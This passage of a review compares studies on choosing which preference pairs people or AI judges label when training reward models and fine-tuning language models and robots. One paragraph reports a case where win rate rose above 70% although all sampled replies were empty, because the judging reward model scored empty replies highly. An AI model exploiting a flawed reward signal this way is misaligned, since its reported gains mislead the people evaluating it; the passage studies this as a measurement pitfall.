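Such a setting is ideal for ranking pairs because each item has its own value, and learning about one reveals nothing about another unless the two have been compared, directly or through other items. A reward model, however, can generalise from one pair to similar pairs, so random queries are less wasteful.

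Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report an even larger gain in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. Their method needed fewer than 20,000 answers to match ordinary training on 200,000, and they extrapolate that a million answers could match a billion. But besides choosing informative queries, the method updates the models as answers arrive, changes the training signal and uses a network that models its own uncertainty. The main comparison is with training on a fixed set of answers, so it doesn't show how much of the tenfold gain comes from the choice of queries.

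### Why the results differ

The benefit of ranking pairs depends on how much they differ in usefulness. If they are all about equally useful, ranking gains little over random choice, even when every pair is good. In the experiments by Oh and colleagues, a single model wrote all the replies to a prompt, so most pairs were probably about equally useful. Melikidze and colleagues drew on 30 models of very different sizes, and some of their pairs were much more useful than others. Both studies tried rules that favour large gaps between replies, but only Melikidze and colleagues found a clear benefit. The rules also estimated the gaps in different ways, which may account for some of the difference in results.

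Strong starting models could explain why ranking didn't help in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, but the experiments didn't isolate this factor. Melikidze and colleagues found that the choice of pairs made a large difference even though they also began with a capable model. A better way of learning from each answer can also reduce the benefit of choosing pairs. PreferenceEKF gained far less from choosing its pairs than an ensemble did.

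Ranking should help most when people have answered some of the pairs in the pool but not all of them. Before anyone has answered a query, a score based on the reward model is little better than noise, and once people have answered every pair, the order no longer matters. Zhao and Jun's results show that the best rule can change as answers accumulate. A method that spread its queries over the whole range of features did well early on but then stalled because it ignored the answers. Choosing the pairs with the smallest estimated gap was slow at first but caught up later.

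**The uncertainty estimate.** Shin and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the uncertainty estimate matters, since they applied the same score to two of them. Ranking pairs by disagreement averaged 98 with an ensemble and 72 with dropout, compared with 87 for random pairs, so a poor estimate turned a gain into a loss. The study didn't measure calibration directly, so we can't tell exactly what was wrong with the dropout estimates. But when a program scores thousands of candidates and takes the highest, some of them will be there because the estimate was wrong.

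Which selection rule is best depends on how success is measured. InfoMax was slightly better than random choice for training a reward model but clearly worse for fine-tuning. DeltaQwen was the best rule for fine-tuning and the worst for training a reward model. Some measures can also improve while the model gets worse. In one example from Oh and colleagues, the win rate had risen above 70% after 500 training steps even though all 16 sampled replies were empty, because the reward model used as the judge gave empty replies high scores.

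### From replies to trajectories

Choosing pairs with large quality gaps works well in fine-tuning, but that probably doesn't carry over to robots that learn through a reward model. DPO trains directly on the two replies, so a good reply is a valuable example even if it was predictably the better one. In the usual loop for robots, the preferred clip only helps to fit the reward model and isn't an example for the agent to imitate, so a predictable answer adds little. The reward-model results are therefore more relevant to robots, and DeltaUCB's lead over random choice was smaller there, at 6 points out of 100.

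The argument from strong starting models is also weaker for robots like those in this literature, which usually begin with untrained networks. In many early pairs, the robot flails in both trajectories, so the share of useful pairs is likely to be lower than among a language model's replies, and a good ranking can help more. But the reward model is also untrained at first, so it can't yet be used to identify the useful pairs. PEBBLE's exploration phase and the skills in S-EPOA address this by improving the pool before anyone answers a query, which also helps random choice.

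Zhao and Jun's setting is closer to robotics. Their reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, as in the work by Sadigh and Bıyık, and their argument applies to any pair of options with such features. But it assumes that people can answer near-ties at least slightly better than chance. Readers can study two similar replies for as long as they like, whereas a small difference between two 1.5-second clips may be invisible. A score that ranks near-ties highest could therefore work for text and fail for video.

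Whether ranking is worth the time depends on who answers the queries. In the experiments by Oh and colleagues, one cycle of choosing pairs and training on them took 181 seconds with ranking and 9 seconds without it. That twentyfold difference is hard to justify when an AI judge answers almost instantly. If each cycle covers 64 pairs, as the training settings suggest, ranking adds less than three seconds per pair. The contractors who compared robot clips took three to five seconds per query, so if they had to wait for the ranking, it would have to reduce the number of queries by about 35% to 47% to match random selection on total time. If the program can score the next batch while people answer the current one, most of that delay disappears.
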